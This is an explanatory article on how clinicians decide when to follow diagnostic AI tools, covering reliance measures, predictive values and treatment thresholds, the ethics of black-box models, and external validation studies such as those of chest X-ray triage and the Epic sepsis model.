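# How Clinicians Decide When to Rely on AI Diagnostic Tools

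## What selective reliance on diagnostic AI means

Diagnostic AI tools are programs that look for disease in medical images, estimate a patient's risk from the health record, or suggest diagnoses in reply to a written question. Many clinicians who use such a tool follow it only some of the time. Selective reliance means following a tool for some results, patients or decisions and checking it or setting it aside for others, based on evidence of where it is accurate.

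At a public clinic in Singapore, for example, a program called Lunit INSIGHT CXR has analysed chest X-rays since January 2025. When the program returns "normal", the family doctor can look at the film, agree, and send the patient home before a radiologist (the specialist who formally reports the image) has seen it. When it returns "abnormal", the doctor often waits for the radiologist. Kuang, Fong and colleagues spoke to 20 doctors at the clinic for *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage Program* (2026). Some of the doctors waited because they thought the program flagged too much.

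This division came partly from the clinic, which had set the program to miss as little as possible, even though that meant more false alarms. The clinic's default workflow lets doctors act on a film marked "normal" and moves an "abnormal" one up the radiologists' queue, though doctors may depart from the default in either direction. So an institution does some of the selecting when it sets up a tool, and a doctor who just follows the default may never have weighed the evidence herself.

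### How the tools reach clinicians

What a clinician can be selective about depends on the form in which the tool arrives.

Some tools triage cases by sorting the queue. In England's National Health Service, radiologists report only 22% to 26% of chest X-rays on the day of the test, according to *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device in recognizing normal chest radiographs*. A sorting tool can move the films that are likely abnormal forward. The clinician then relies on the tool for the order in which to read the films. A mistake in that order is hard to notice because a film the tool wrongly cleared stays further back in the queue.

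A tool can also act as a second reader, where it and a clinician each read the same image and the clinician settles any difference. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and cite a tool for detecting bleeding in the skull that worked best in this role. Other tools mark the image while the clinician is reading it. The Singapore program overlays a heat map, which puts a coloured patch over each suspicious area, and shows a table of possible abnormalities beside it. A doctor can rely on these marks partially, by looking where the patch is but ignoring the label that comes with it. The marks also direct the doctor's attention before the doctor has formed an opinion.

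Risk scores use data from the health record. The clinician sees a number, or an alert when the number crosses a threshold, as with warnings for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). A doctor who doubts a sepsis alert can't check it against a single image, as a radiologist can with a mark on a scan, and has to reassess the patient.

Large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind tools such as ChatGPT, fit none of these patterns well. Clinicians choose which cases to ask about and which facts to type in, so selection begins before there is any result. The LLM may also give fluent reasons for its answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which explanations from an LLM, on their own, made people rely more on both its correct and incorrect answers. The participants were general users, so it is unclear how large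 the effect would be among clinicians.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, though writers on AI in medicine often use the terms interchangeably. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later work still builds on, distinguishes the two. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In its model, beliefs about a machine influence a person's attitude towards it, the attitude influences their intention to use it, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow.

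Trust in a tool does not always lead to an intention to rely on it, and that intention does not always lead to reliance. An operator may trust a machine and intend to use it but lack the time to switch it on. A clinician may trust a diagnostic tool in general but reject its result for a particular patient. People can also rely on advice from a source they distrust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but concludes that the advice is still the best option available.

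*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared what people reported about their reliance on an AI system with how often they took its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so the reported attitude accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. The participants were not clinicians, and a single correlation is limited evidence, but the result is a reason for caution about surveys that use doctors' stated trust as a measure of what they do.

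Lee and See also noticed that people can trust a whole machine or just one of its functions, a distinction they called functional specificity. A clinician might trust a chest X-ray tool to detect fluid around the lung but doubt it on small nodules. Selective reliance roughly means acting on such differences in trust.

### When the clinician and the tool differ

To find out whether a person relied on a tool, researchers need to know what the person thought beforehand. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have the person decide, see the tool's result, and decide again. If the first judgement and the tool's result differ on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right, and the person can either keep the first judgement or switch, which gives four possible outcomes.

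| First judgement | Tool's result | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Follows the tool | Correct reliance on the tool |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first judgement | Incorrect reliance on oneself (under-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first judgement | Correct reliance on oneself |
| Right | Wrong | Follows the tool | Incorrect reliance on the tool (over-reliance) |

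Two ratios summarise a run of such cases:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the person switched to the tool's right answer}}{\text{cases where the person began wrong and the tool was right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the person kept a right answer against the tool}}{\text{cases where the person began right and the tool was wrong}}$$

Suppose a radiologist and a tool disagree on 20 of 100 films. The tool is right on 12 of them, and she switches to its answer on 9, so her relative AI reliance is 75%. She was initially right on the other 8 but keeps her answer on only 4, so her relative self-reliance is 50%, which means she is better at accepting good advice than at rejecting bad advice.

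An observer who knew only that she followed the tool on 13 of the 20 films would have missed that. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) works through the extremes. A tool might be right two times in three, and a person might follow it two times in three and override it (make a final decision that contradicts it) the rest of the time. At that same rate of following, the final decisions are all correct if the person overrides only wrong results, but only a third are correct if every override contradicts a right result.

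The table leaves out every case in which the clinician and the tool agree from the start, because these cases don't show whether the clinician relied on the tool. If a radiologist and the tool both read a film as normal, her report would look the same whether she relied on the tool or ignored it. If both are wrong, it is also unclear whether the tool did any harm, since she might have missed the tumour without it. Occasionally she looks again and reaches a conclusion that differs from both her first reading and the tool's. Schemmer and colleagues treat that as collaboration and also leave it out of the count.

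*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) sets out all eight combinations of first judgement, advice and final decision. It shows that an older scheme, unlike the one in the table, counts a case as over-reliance when all three are wrong. Of the 22 studies reviewed, ten used the older scheme and ten used the one in the table, so over-reliance rates from the two groups cannot be compared directly.

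Agreeing with the AI may itself have effects that the table cannot show. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people examine an AI system's reasoning less closely when they already agree with its conclusion. A clinician might stop investigating sooner if the AI confirms her first impression.

The method is also hard to apply in practice, because it needs a first judgement from the clinician, and in ordinary work there often isn't one. *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare* (2024) reports interviews about a proposed AI tool that would check X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. One interviewee expected to read the AI report if it was already there when the image came up. LLM output is also hard to fit into the table, because a list of possible diagnoses can be partly right, and the clinician and the model can disagree while both are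 wrong.

The research behind the table is also fairly far removed from clinical practice. Schemmer and colleagues tested their measure on 200 people who sorted fake hotel reviews from real ones. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) used a more medical task, telling colds, influenza and dengue fever apart, but its 46 participants were lay people, as were those in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

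*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives the common definition of "appropriate reliance" as agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong, but notes that the term is not well defined. Clinicians cannot deliberately meet that standard, because they do not yet know the right answer. Schemmer and colleagues judge reliance over a whole series of cases, and call it appropriate if the person using the tool does better than the person or the tool would alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) sets its benchmark at the best result anyone could reach by combining the person's information with the tool's. Selective reliance concerns how the clinician decides, so a doctor can use good evidence about which results to follow and still be wrong about a particular image.

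### Names for the errors

Over-reliance is following a tool's result when it is wrong. Staff in the feeding-tube interviews feared that a junior doctor would see that a tube was misplaced but lack the confidence to overrule a program that had marked it as correctly placed. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring a result when it is right, as when a doctor who has grown used to false alarms from a chest X-ray tool dismisses its flag on a real pneumonia. Lee and See use the older terms misuse and disuse for much the same failures.

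Both words describe what happened in a case, while automation bias and automation neglect are tendencies that help to produce such cases. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly, but only 45.5% when the AI suggestion was deliberately wrong. Automation neglect is the tendency to give a machine's output less weight than its accuracy warrants. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and did no better on average with them than without.

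The distinction between over-reliance and automation bias matters when assigning a cause. A clinician who carefully checks a wrong result and still accepts it has over-relied on the tool without automation bias. A clinician who accepts a correct result without checking it has shown automation bias, even though it caused no harm in that case.

### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Four measures recur in tests of diagnostic tools. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the tool flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears. Prevalence is the share of the patients tested who have the condition. Predictive value is the probability that a result is correct in a given group of patients. It is called positive predictive value for results that indicate disease and negative predictive value for results that do not.

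Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a tool performs when the patient's true condition is already known. A clinician has the result but doesn't know the true condition, so she usually needs the predictive value, which is the probability that the result is correct. Von Felten and colleagues point out that physicians often give a test's sensitivity when asked for its positive predictive value. In their mammography example, the sensitivity is 80% but the positive predictive value is only about 7%, because so few of the women have cancer.

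At the setting the Singapore clinic chose, the chest X-ray program had a sensitivity of 93.2% and a specificity of 71.7%. Its negative predictive value was 91.3%, so about one "normal" result in eleven was wrong. Its positive predictive value was 76.7%, so nearly one "abnormal" result in four was wrong, which fits the doctors' complaint about false alarms. The four figures are consistent only if about half the films in the test were abnormal. The predictive values will be different where that proportion is different.

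### What different studies can observe

Interviews and surveys capture clinicians' attitudes and their own accounts of what they do. Researchers who watch clinicians at work or examine usage records can see behaviour, but often have no independent way to tell whether the tool or the clinician was right. Validation studies compare a tool's results with the correct answers, but may involve no clinicians. Experiments on cases with known answers, including vignette studies (in which clinicians decide on written or simulated cases), can show both behaviour and correctness, though no patient's care depends on the decision.

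A study's setting can matter as much as the measure it uses. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) contrasts its study of routine care with the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays under controlled conditions. It examines how radiologists handled an AI tool for blood clots in the lung, and finds that this changed over time and varied considerably between radiologists.

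Patient outcomes are the hardest data to get because they require follow-up, and even then a change in deaths or complications does not show whether clinicians relied on the tool well. Few studies cover attitudes, behaviour, correctness and outcomes together. In the review by Strong and colleagues, 57 of the 140 studies measured trust. Of those, 41 used self-report, 17 looked at behaviour such as overrides, and only 6 checked whether trust matched the tool's performance (some used more than one method). Most of the 140 studies reported favourable results, but usually for task performance, such as accuracy or reading time. One evaluation of a sepsis alert tracked both how often clinicians acted on the alert and a risk-adjusted death rate.

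In the Singapore study, Kuang and colleagues recorded what doctors said about the program and about how they used it. As is usual in this research, they did not assess whether patients who went home early on a "normal" result came to harm.

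## When following a tool's result is justified

The predictive value of a tool's result depends on the tool's sensitivity and specificity and on the prevalence of the disease. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the predictive value from these three.

The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A 15% probability of disease is odds of 0.15 to 0.85, or about 0.18. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

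$$\text{odds of disease after the result} = \text{odds of disease before the result} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The likelihood ratio measures how much more often a result occurs in patients who have the disease than in patients who don't. Positive and negative results have different ratios:

$$LR^{+} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1 - \text{specificity}} \qquad\qquad LR^{-} = \frac{1 - \text{sensitivity}}{\text{specificity}}$$

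### An example: clots in the lung

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot lodged in a lung artery. Radiologists look for one on a CT scan taken after an injection of dye. *Deep learning for pulmonary embolism detection on computed tomography pulmonary angiogram* (Soffer and colleagues, 2021) pooled five studies of programs that detect these clots and found a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.86. Most of the studies it reviewed had a high risk of bias, so these figures are only an illustration here. Suppose 15% of the patients scanned have a clot, which is close to the 15.8% in a group of 1,202 patients that *Applications of artificial intelligence in computed tomography imaging for phenotyping pulmonary hypertension* cites.

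The likelihood ratio is 0.88/0.14, or about 6.3, for a positive result and 0.12/0.86, or about 0.14, for a negative one. A positive result raises the odds of disease from 0.18 to 1.11, a probability of 53%. A negative result lowers them to 0.025, a probability of 2.4%, so a negative result is correct about 98% of the time.

Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 people scanned, 150 have a clot. The tool flags 132 of them and misses 18. Of the 850 without a clot, it clears 731 and wrongly flags 119. So 132 of its 251 positive results are correct, as are 731 of its 749 negative results.

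A clinician can therefore rationally accept this tool's negatives and check its positives. If she accepted every result, she would make 137 errors per 1,000 patients. If she checked only the flagged scans, and her checks were always right, she would reread a quarter of the scans and make only 18 errors, all of them clots the tool missed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* reports that radiologists in one hospital system agreed with their embolism tool's negatives more often than with its positives (97% against 84%).

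The balance depends on the patients and the tool. The table repeats the calculation for groups with fewer and more clots. It also uses newer accuracy figures from *Performance of FDA-Approved AI Algorithms in Detecting Acute Pulmonary Embolism* (DePry, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), which pooled six studies of two commercial tools and found a sensitivity of 92.5% and a specificity of 98.2%.

| Patients with a clot | Positives right, 2021 figures | Negatives right, 2021 figures | Positives right, 2025 figures | Negatives right, 2025 figures |
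|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 99.3% | 73% | 99.6% |
| 15% | 53% | 97.6% | 90% | 98.7% |
| 40% | 81% | 91.5% | 97% | 95.2% |

The 2025 figures give much less reason to check every positive. But the 90% in the middle row is an average that describes none of the six studies well. At the same 15% prevalence, 74% to 80% of positives would be right based on the accuracy reported in four of the studies, compared with 98% and 99% in the other two. Five of the six tested the same product. DePry and colleagues suspect that the results vary because of differences in patients, image quality and how researchers established who really had a clot.

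A clinician can also start from her own estimate for a patient instead of the prevalence. She might put the chance of a clot at 40% if the patient has a swollen leg and has just had surgery. On the 2021 figures, a negative result would still leave a probability of 8.5%, so she might check a negative result that she would accept for a patient at lower risk. This calculation is valid only if the tool's errors are unrelated to the evidence behind her estimate. If she has already looked at the scan and seen nothing, a negative result from the tool should lower her estimate by less than the ratio of 0.14 implies, because both readings come from the same image.

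### What it costs to act, wait or check

The right decision for a doctor depends on both the probability of disease and how much harm each possible error would do. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) shows how to derive the decision from the benefits and risks of treating and testing. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews how researchers have applied the method to tuberculosis.

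Write *B* for what a patient with the disease gains from treatment, and *H* for the harm that treatment does to a patient without it. If the probability of disease is *p*, treating brings an expected gain of *pB* and an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*H*. These are equal at the treatment threshold:

$$p^{*} = \frac{H}{H + B}$$

It is better to treat above this probability and to wait below it. If *B* is ten times *H*, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. A positive result from the embolism tool is right only 53% of the time, but that is well above 9%, so it would justify treatment if nobody could check the result in time.

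The threshold varies between patients with the same suspected disease. De Rooij and colleagues describe a vignette study of patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis, in which clinicians' decisions implied a threshold of 3.4% for an unstable hospital patient and 79.6% for a stable one. A result that put the probability of tuberculosis at 53% would justify treating the unstable patient but not the stable one.

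Doctors also tend to want more certainty than the formula requires. The calculated threshold for treating one form of tuberculosis is about a 2% to 3% chance of disease, but most physicians said they would not treat below 20% to 50%. They may regard a death caused by unnecessary treatment as worse than a death from untreated disease. A doctor who thinks this way could reject a tool's positive result without having misjudged the tool's accuracy.

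A result can change the decision only if it moves the patient across the treatment threshold. Whether it can do so depends on the probability of disease beforehand. The limits, expressed as odds, are:

$$\text{lower limit} = \frac{H/B}{LR^{+}} \qquad\qquad \text{upper limit} = \frac{H/B}{LR^{-}}$$

With *B* at ten times *H* and the 2021 accuracy figures, the range of probabilities runs from 1.6% to 42%. Below 1.6%, even a positive result leaves the patient's probability under the 9% threshold, and above 42%, even a negative result leaves it over. Outside the range, a clinician deciding on treatment loses nothing by ignoring the tool, even when its result is right.

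Similar reasoning shows how much burden a check can impose and still be worth doing. Suppose the check is always right. Without it, a doctor who treats after a positive result treats unnecessarily 47% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.47*H*. A doctor who does nothing after a negative result misses a clot 2.4% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.024*B*, or 0.24*H* if *B* is ten times *H*. If the burden of checking is between 0.24*H* and 0.47*H*, only positive results are worth checking. Below that range, both are worth checking, and above it, neither is.

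When *B* is more than about 20 times *H*, checking negatives becomes more important than checking positives, even though 98% of negatives are right, because a missed clot is so much worse than unnecessary treatment. The policy of accepting negatives and checking positives therefore depends on a judgement about harm as well as on predictive values. The burden of the check matters too. A second look at an existing scan takes a radiologist's time, while a new scan exposes the patient to more radiation and dye.

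Existing practice gives some idea of how much risk of a missed clot doctors accept. The trial protocol *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism* cites a calculation, made with Pauker and Kassirer's method, that doctors should not start blood tests for a clot if its probability is below 1.8%. After a negative result from the embolism tool, the probability of a clot is 2.4% on the 2021 figures, which is above that threshold, and 1.3% on the 2025 figures, which is below it. The comparison is loose because the threshold is for starting tests, not for rereading an existing scan. *Ruling out pulmonary embolism across different healthcare settings* notes that no strategy for excluding a clot has a failure rate of zero. Among patients referred to hospital, it found failure rates of 0.65% to 0.81% for strategies that adjust a blood test's cutoff for age, and 2.10% to 3.06% for more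 efficient ones that adjust it for clinical probability.

These formulas treat the result as a yes or no. Mungan objects in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that many tests produce a score, and that the best cutoff depends on how likely the disease was before the test. Many AI tools also compute a score but report only whether it passed a cutoff. A clinician who sees only the yes or no cannot tell a borderline positive from a strong one, and so cannot use that difference to decide which positives to check.

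### When selection beats following the tool every time

A clinician who overrides a tool has to be right often enough to make up for the correct results she rejects. Suppose a diagnosis has a yes-or-no answer, the clinician alone is right 80% of the time, the tool is right 90% of the time, and a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. Both are right in 72% of cases (0.8 × 0.9) and both are wrong in 2%. Only the tool is right in 18%, and only the clinician in 8%, so they disagree in 26%.

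If she settles a share *q* of the disagreements correctly, her final accuracy is:

$$0.72 + 0.26\,q$$

To beat the tool's 90% accuracy, she needs *q*, the share of disagreements she settles correctly, to be above 0.18/0.26, or about 69%. Always following the tool would give her exactly that share, so choosing between the two answers helps only if she can recognise some of the cases where the tool is wrong. Settling each disagreement by coin toss would give her 85% accuracy, which is better than working alone but worse than always following the tool. Settling every disagreement correctly would give her 98%.

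A clinician may not need to judge each of a tool's results individually. Suppose the tool is right on 90% of scans overall but only half of the poor-quality ones, which make up a tenth of the total. It must then be right on just over 94% of the good scans. Suppose also that the clinician is right on 80% of scans, whether good or poor. If she follows the tool on the good scans and her own reading on the poor ones, she is right 93% of the time. She needs to know which scans are poor and that she reads them more accurately than the tool does, but she doesn't need to spot particular errors.

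It is optimistic to assume that the tool and the clinician make errors independently, because both can get a faint or unusual finding wrong. In the next table, their accuracies stay at 90% and 80%, and only the rate at which both are wrong on the same case changes.

| Both wrong | They disagree | Share of disagreements she must settle correctly to match the tool | Best possible accuracy | Accuracy when they agree |
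|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| 2% (independent) | 26% | 69% | 98% | 97% |
| 5% | 20% | 75% | 95% | 94% |
| 10% | 10% | 100% | 90% | 89% |

As shared errors increase, the clinician has fewer chances to correct the tool and needs stronger grounds to override it. In the bottom row, she is wrong every time the tool is, so no override can help. Agreement also becomes less reassuring. In that row, the results they agree on are slightly less likely to be right than the tool's results overall.

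DePry and colleagues report a study that hints at how far such errors overlap in practice. The tool CINA-PE found 76% of the clots that radiologists had at first overlooked, which would cut their miss rate from 15.6% to 3.8%. It found 93.9% of all the clots in the study, so if its misses had been independent of the radiologists', it should have found about 94% of the overlooked clots too. The clots that radiologists missed were apparently harder for the tool as well. Training may add to the overlap, because the tool in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* learned from scans that experts had annotated and could have picked up their mistakes.

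### Following too often and following in the wrong cases

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* separates two kinds of loss, one from following an AI too often or too rarely and the other from following it in the wrong cases. It argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance leads to contradictory readings of the same experiment. If people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to have relied on it too little. But in several such experiments, most of the loss came from accepting wrong recommendations, which counts as relying on it too much.

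The paper therefore defines the level of reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from her own. It then compares four scores:

- the baseline, which is the better of always following the AI and never following it;
- the benchmark *R*, which an ideal reasoner would reach by choosing between the two answers with all the available information;
- the constrained benchmark *R*<sup>m</sup>, which the ideal reasoner would reach if she had to follow the AI as often as the real person did;
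- the real person's score *S*.

The gap between the baseline and the benchmark, Δ, is the most that choosing well could add. The shortfall splits into two parts:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^{m}}{\Delta} \qquad\qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^{m} - S}{\Delta}$$

If the available information were good enough to settle every disagreement in the earlier example of 100 cases with independent errors, the baseline would be 90, the benchmark 98, and Δ 8. Dr A follows the tool in all 26 disagreements and scores 90. An ideal reasoner forced to follow it every time would also score 90, so Dr A's whole shortfall is reliance loss. Dr B follows the tool in 18 of the 26 disagreements, which is the right number, but she was right in 4 of those 18. She also keeps her own answer in 4 cases where the tool was right. She scores 90 too, and her whole shortfall is discrimination loss. Telling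 Dr B to trust the tool more or less would not help her, because she needs a better way to tell when it is right.

Measuring the loss by the score also gives small errors little weight. A person who follows advice that turns out to be wrong has a small expected loss if her own answer was no more likely to be right.

The paper applies these measures to three earlier experiments, none of them clinical. In one, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. They followed it slightly too often, but this reduced their performance only a little, and most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI so much better than they were that even an ideal reasoner gained almost nothing by consulting the human answer. An experiment like that can hardly show the benefit of choosing when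 to follow the AI. The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different, as medical images are. The main reanalyses used a method that tends to overestimate it, although a more cautious estimate supported the same conclusions.

The same researchers later turned to what each party knows. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure what a tool could add to a clinician's existing decisions:

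$$\text{added value of the tool} = R(\text{clinician's decisions and tool's results}) - R(\text{clinician's decisions})$$

Here *R* is the best expected score that an ideal reasoner could reach with the information in brackets. A value near zero means the tool is uninformative or the clinician's decisions already reflect what it detects. Swapping their roles gives the value the clinician adds to the tool. If that is near zero, her overrides cannot be expected to improve on accepting its results. It may be well above zero if she knows something the tool was never given, such as a detail missing from the structured health record. Guo and colleagues demonstrate the measure on chest X-rays. In their separate experiment with online participants, people improved more when the AI had more of the information that their own judgements lacked.

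### Whether a record of accuracy is enough

All these calculations need only a tool's record of right and wrong answers, so they would work for a black box, a system where nobody can follow how it gets from input to result. Philosophers disagree about whether such a record justifies a doctor in relying on the tool.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London argues that accuracy can be enough to justify relying on a system, even if neither the system nor the expert using it can justify a recommendation from medicine's causal knowledge. His reasons are that doctors already make many decisions whose basis is opaque, and that where causal knowledge is incomplete, verifying that a method works can matter more than explaining how.

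Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, support this position with a theory of knowledge they call computational reliabilism. Under this theory, a doctor is justified in believing a result if a reliable process produced it, and evidence of reliability can come from outside the algorithm. They accept that black boxes need reliability indicators of their own.

Their claim is about belief, and they do not think a justified belief is enough to justify action. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, focus on this difference between being justified in believing a result and being ethically justified in acting on it. For example, two doctors can agree that a positive result is 53% likely to be right and still disagree about treatment, because they weigh the harms differently and so have different treatment thresholds.

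Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, accept that testing can establish a model's reliability without anyone knowing how it works. They argue for transparency because it lets a doctor assess a model's reasons as she would a colleague's, and then keep or change her own judgement. In one of their examples, a doctor favours one treatment and a transparent model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She looks into it, learns of a genetic risk she had overlooked, and changes her mind.

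If a black-box model outperforms doctors, a clinician who disagrees with it can keep her own judgement, knowing that it is more likely to be wrong, or defer without knowing where she went wrong. Lim and colleagues think that deferring may compromise her integrity, in the sense of loyalty to her own conclusions, and leave her unable to account fully for the decision. They mention a worse possibility, that she invents an explanation for the recommendation and so deceives herself and the patient.

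A reliabilist can reply that the two options in this dilemma are less evenly balanced than they seem. If the tool and the doctor have the accuracies used above and err independently, the tool is right in 69% of their disagreements. A doctor who can't tell when the tool is wrong should therefore follow it. Discomfort at deferring is a weak reason to choose the diagnosis more likely to be wrong.

The reasons behind a tool's result matter more when they help a clinician identify the cases it gets wrong. A tool's accuracy is measured over a group of cases, and a clinician may have grounds to think that the current case is an exception. If a tool flags a clot but its heat map highlights a rib instead of an artery, a radiologist has a reason to discount the result, however accurate the tool is on average. This holds only if the heat map reflects what drove the result. Lim and colleagues likewise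 count an added explanation as transparent only if it closely follows the original model, and they acknowledge that this may prove impossible for the models worth using.

Some explanations may also be accurate but useless. Lim and colleagues discuss an example from Muralidharan and colleagues, in which a model recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy partly because the patient plays badminton. Lim and colleagues reply that badminton may indicate an active life, and that the doctor could use it to start a conversation about what the patient values. But the doctor would be guessing why badminton affected the recommendation, which is close to the invented explanation they warn against.

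Another objection is that a doctor needs a good argument for the recommendation, whether or not the model used that argument to reach it, and a separate LLM could supply one. Lim and colleagues compare such a system to a skilled rhetorician hired to defend every decision a doctor makes, who would argue persuasively for bad decisions as well as good ones. The same worry applies to an LLM that suggests a diagnosis and then gives reasons for it, if those reasons did not produce the suggestion.

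How much an explanation can add depends on what information the clinician has already used. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* notes that an ideal reasoner who has the case and the AI's answer gains nothing from an explanation derived from them. Real people overlook information, so *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) measures an explanation by the information it offers beyond what their decisions already reflect. In one of its analyses, the case details contained a good deal of information that people had not used, but the explanations on their own supplied little of it. Trials have so far produced mixed evidence on whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong results.

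The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Lim and colleagues treat transparency as one reason among others, without claiming that it is necessary or should always outweigh greater accuracy. They give it less weight in emergencies, where studying a model's reasons can take too long. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but no equally strong case against all medical AI that lacks explanations. A clinician who can check a result against the scan has a safeguard that doesn't depend on the tool's reasons. A risk score comes with no image to check, so it helps her more to know which entries in the record raised it.

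## Validation studies of whether a tool's performance holds

The calculations so far used fixed values for a tool's sensitivity and specificity. Both can change when the tool moves to a new hospital, so a clinician who relies on the published figures may overestimate the tool's accuracy for her own patients. Researchers check for this through external validation, which tests a tool on patients from places or periods other than those used to develop it, and local validation, which tests it on the patients and equipment of the site that will use it.

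### Where accuracy is lost

The makers of the Singapore clinic's chest X-ray program developed it on 146,717 films from one hospital in Seoul, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities*. Patients elsewhere may be older or more likely to have lung scars from past tuberculosis, and other X-ray machines may produce images with different contrast. Any of these differences could make the program miss more disease or raise more false alarms.

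Measured performance also depends on the mix of cases in the test set. Large tumours are easier to find than small ones, so a test set full of advanced cases overstates a tool's sensitivity in a clinic that sees early ones. Researchers often add diseased cases to a test set to have enough to count. *Development and multicenter external validation of a deep learning model* describes a program that looks for hardened ligaments in the spine, tested on equal numbers of people with and without the condition. If only 1% of people had it, the program would find 89 of the 100 cases among 10,000 people and raise 198 false alarms. About 31% of its positive results would be right, compared with about 98% in the half-and-half sample.

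A published accuracy figure also applies to a particular threshold, the score above which the tool classifies a case as positive. *Explainability-informed patient-disjoint evaluation of deep learning for plus disease* tested a model for detecting a sign of serious eye disease in premature babies. Lowering its threshold from 0.5 to 0.0184 raised sensitivity from 64.7% to 98.0% but reduced specificity from 97.9% to 46.8%. Software updates can also change the best threshold. For one tuberculosis program, the best threshold was 0.350 in tests of an earlier version and 0.085 in *Validating the effectiveness of an AI algorithm for pulmonary tuberculosis screening* (2026).

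Researchers also need a reference standard to establish who had the disease, and mistakes in it look like mistakes by the tool. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran a commercial tool on 63,083 films at five NHS hospital sites in a silent trial, in which its results played no part in patients' care. The tool marked 12,422 films as normal. The radiologists' reports, sorted by language software, appeared to contradict it on roughly 750 of these. Experts who reviewed the disagreements attributed 412 to errors by the sorting software and found only 31 clinically important misses.

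Storey and colleagues calculated the rate of such misses as 0.05% by dividing the 31 misses by the total number of films. A doctor who relies on "normal" results needs the rate among only the films marked normal, which is 0.25%, or one in 400.

A radiologist's report can be wrong when the AI is right, so a hospital that counts every disagreement as the tool's mistake may be misjudging the tool. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a UK trial in which the AI and the reports disagreed on 30.3% of films. Expert reviewers found something that needed action in 23.9% of those disagreements, but that figure doesn't show whether the AI or the report was right.

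A tool's accuracy can also decline after a successful test. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* attributes this decline, called drift, to changes in patients, equipment, diagnostic criteria and reporting standards.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to many US hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018 that hundreds of hospitals adopted. In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues published an external validation in hospital patients. At a standard alert threshold, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues cite these figures as their reason for testing the model further in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024).

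Many of these studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic's own studies at three sites reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled three external studies and found 0.65. Almost none of the variation between sites was due to chance, so the pooled figure is a poor guide to performance at a particular hospital.

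One likely cause was that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis, so part of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis came from the doctor's own suspicion. Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed this and let each site adjust the model to its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

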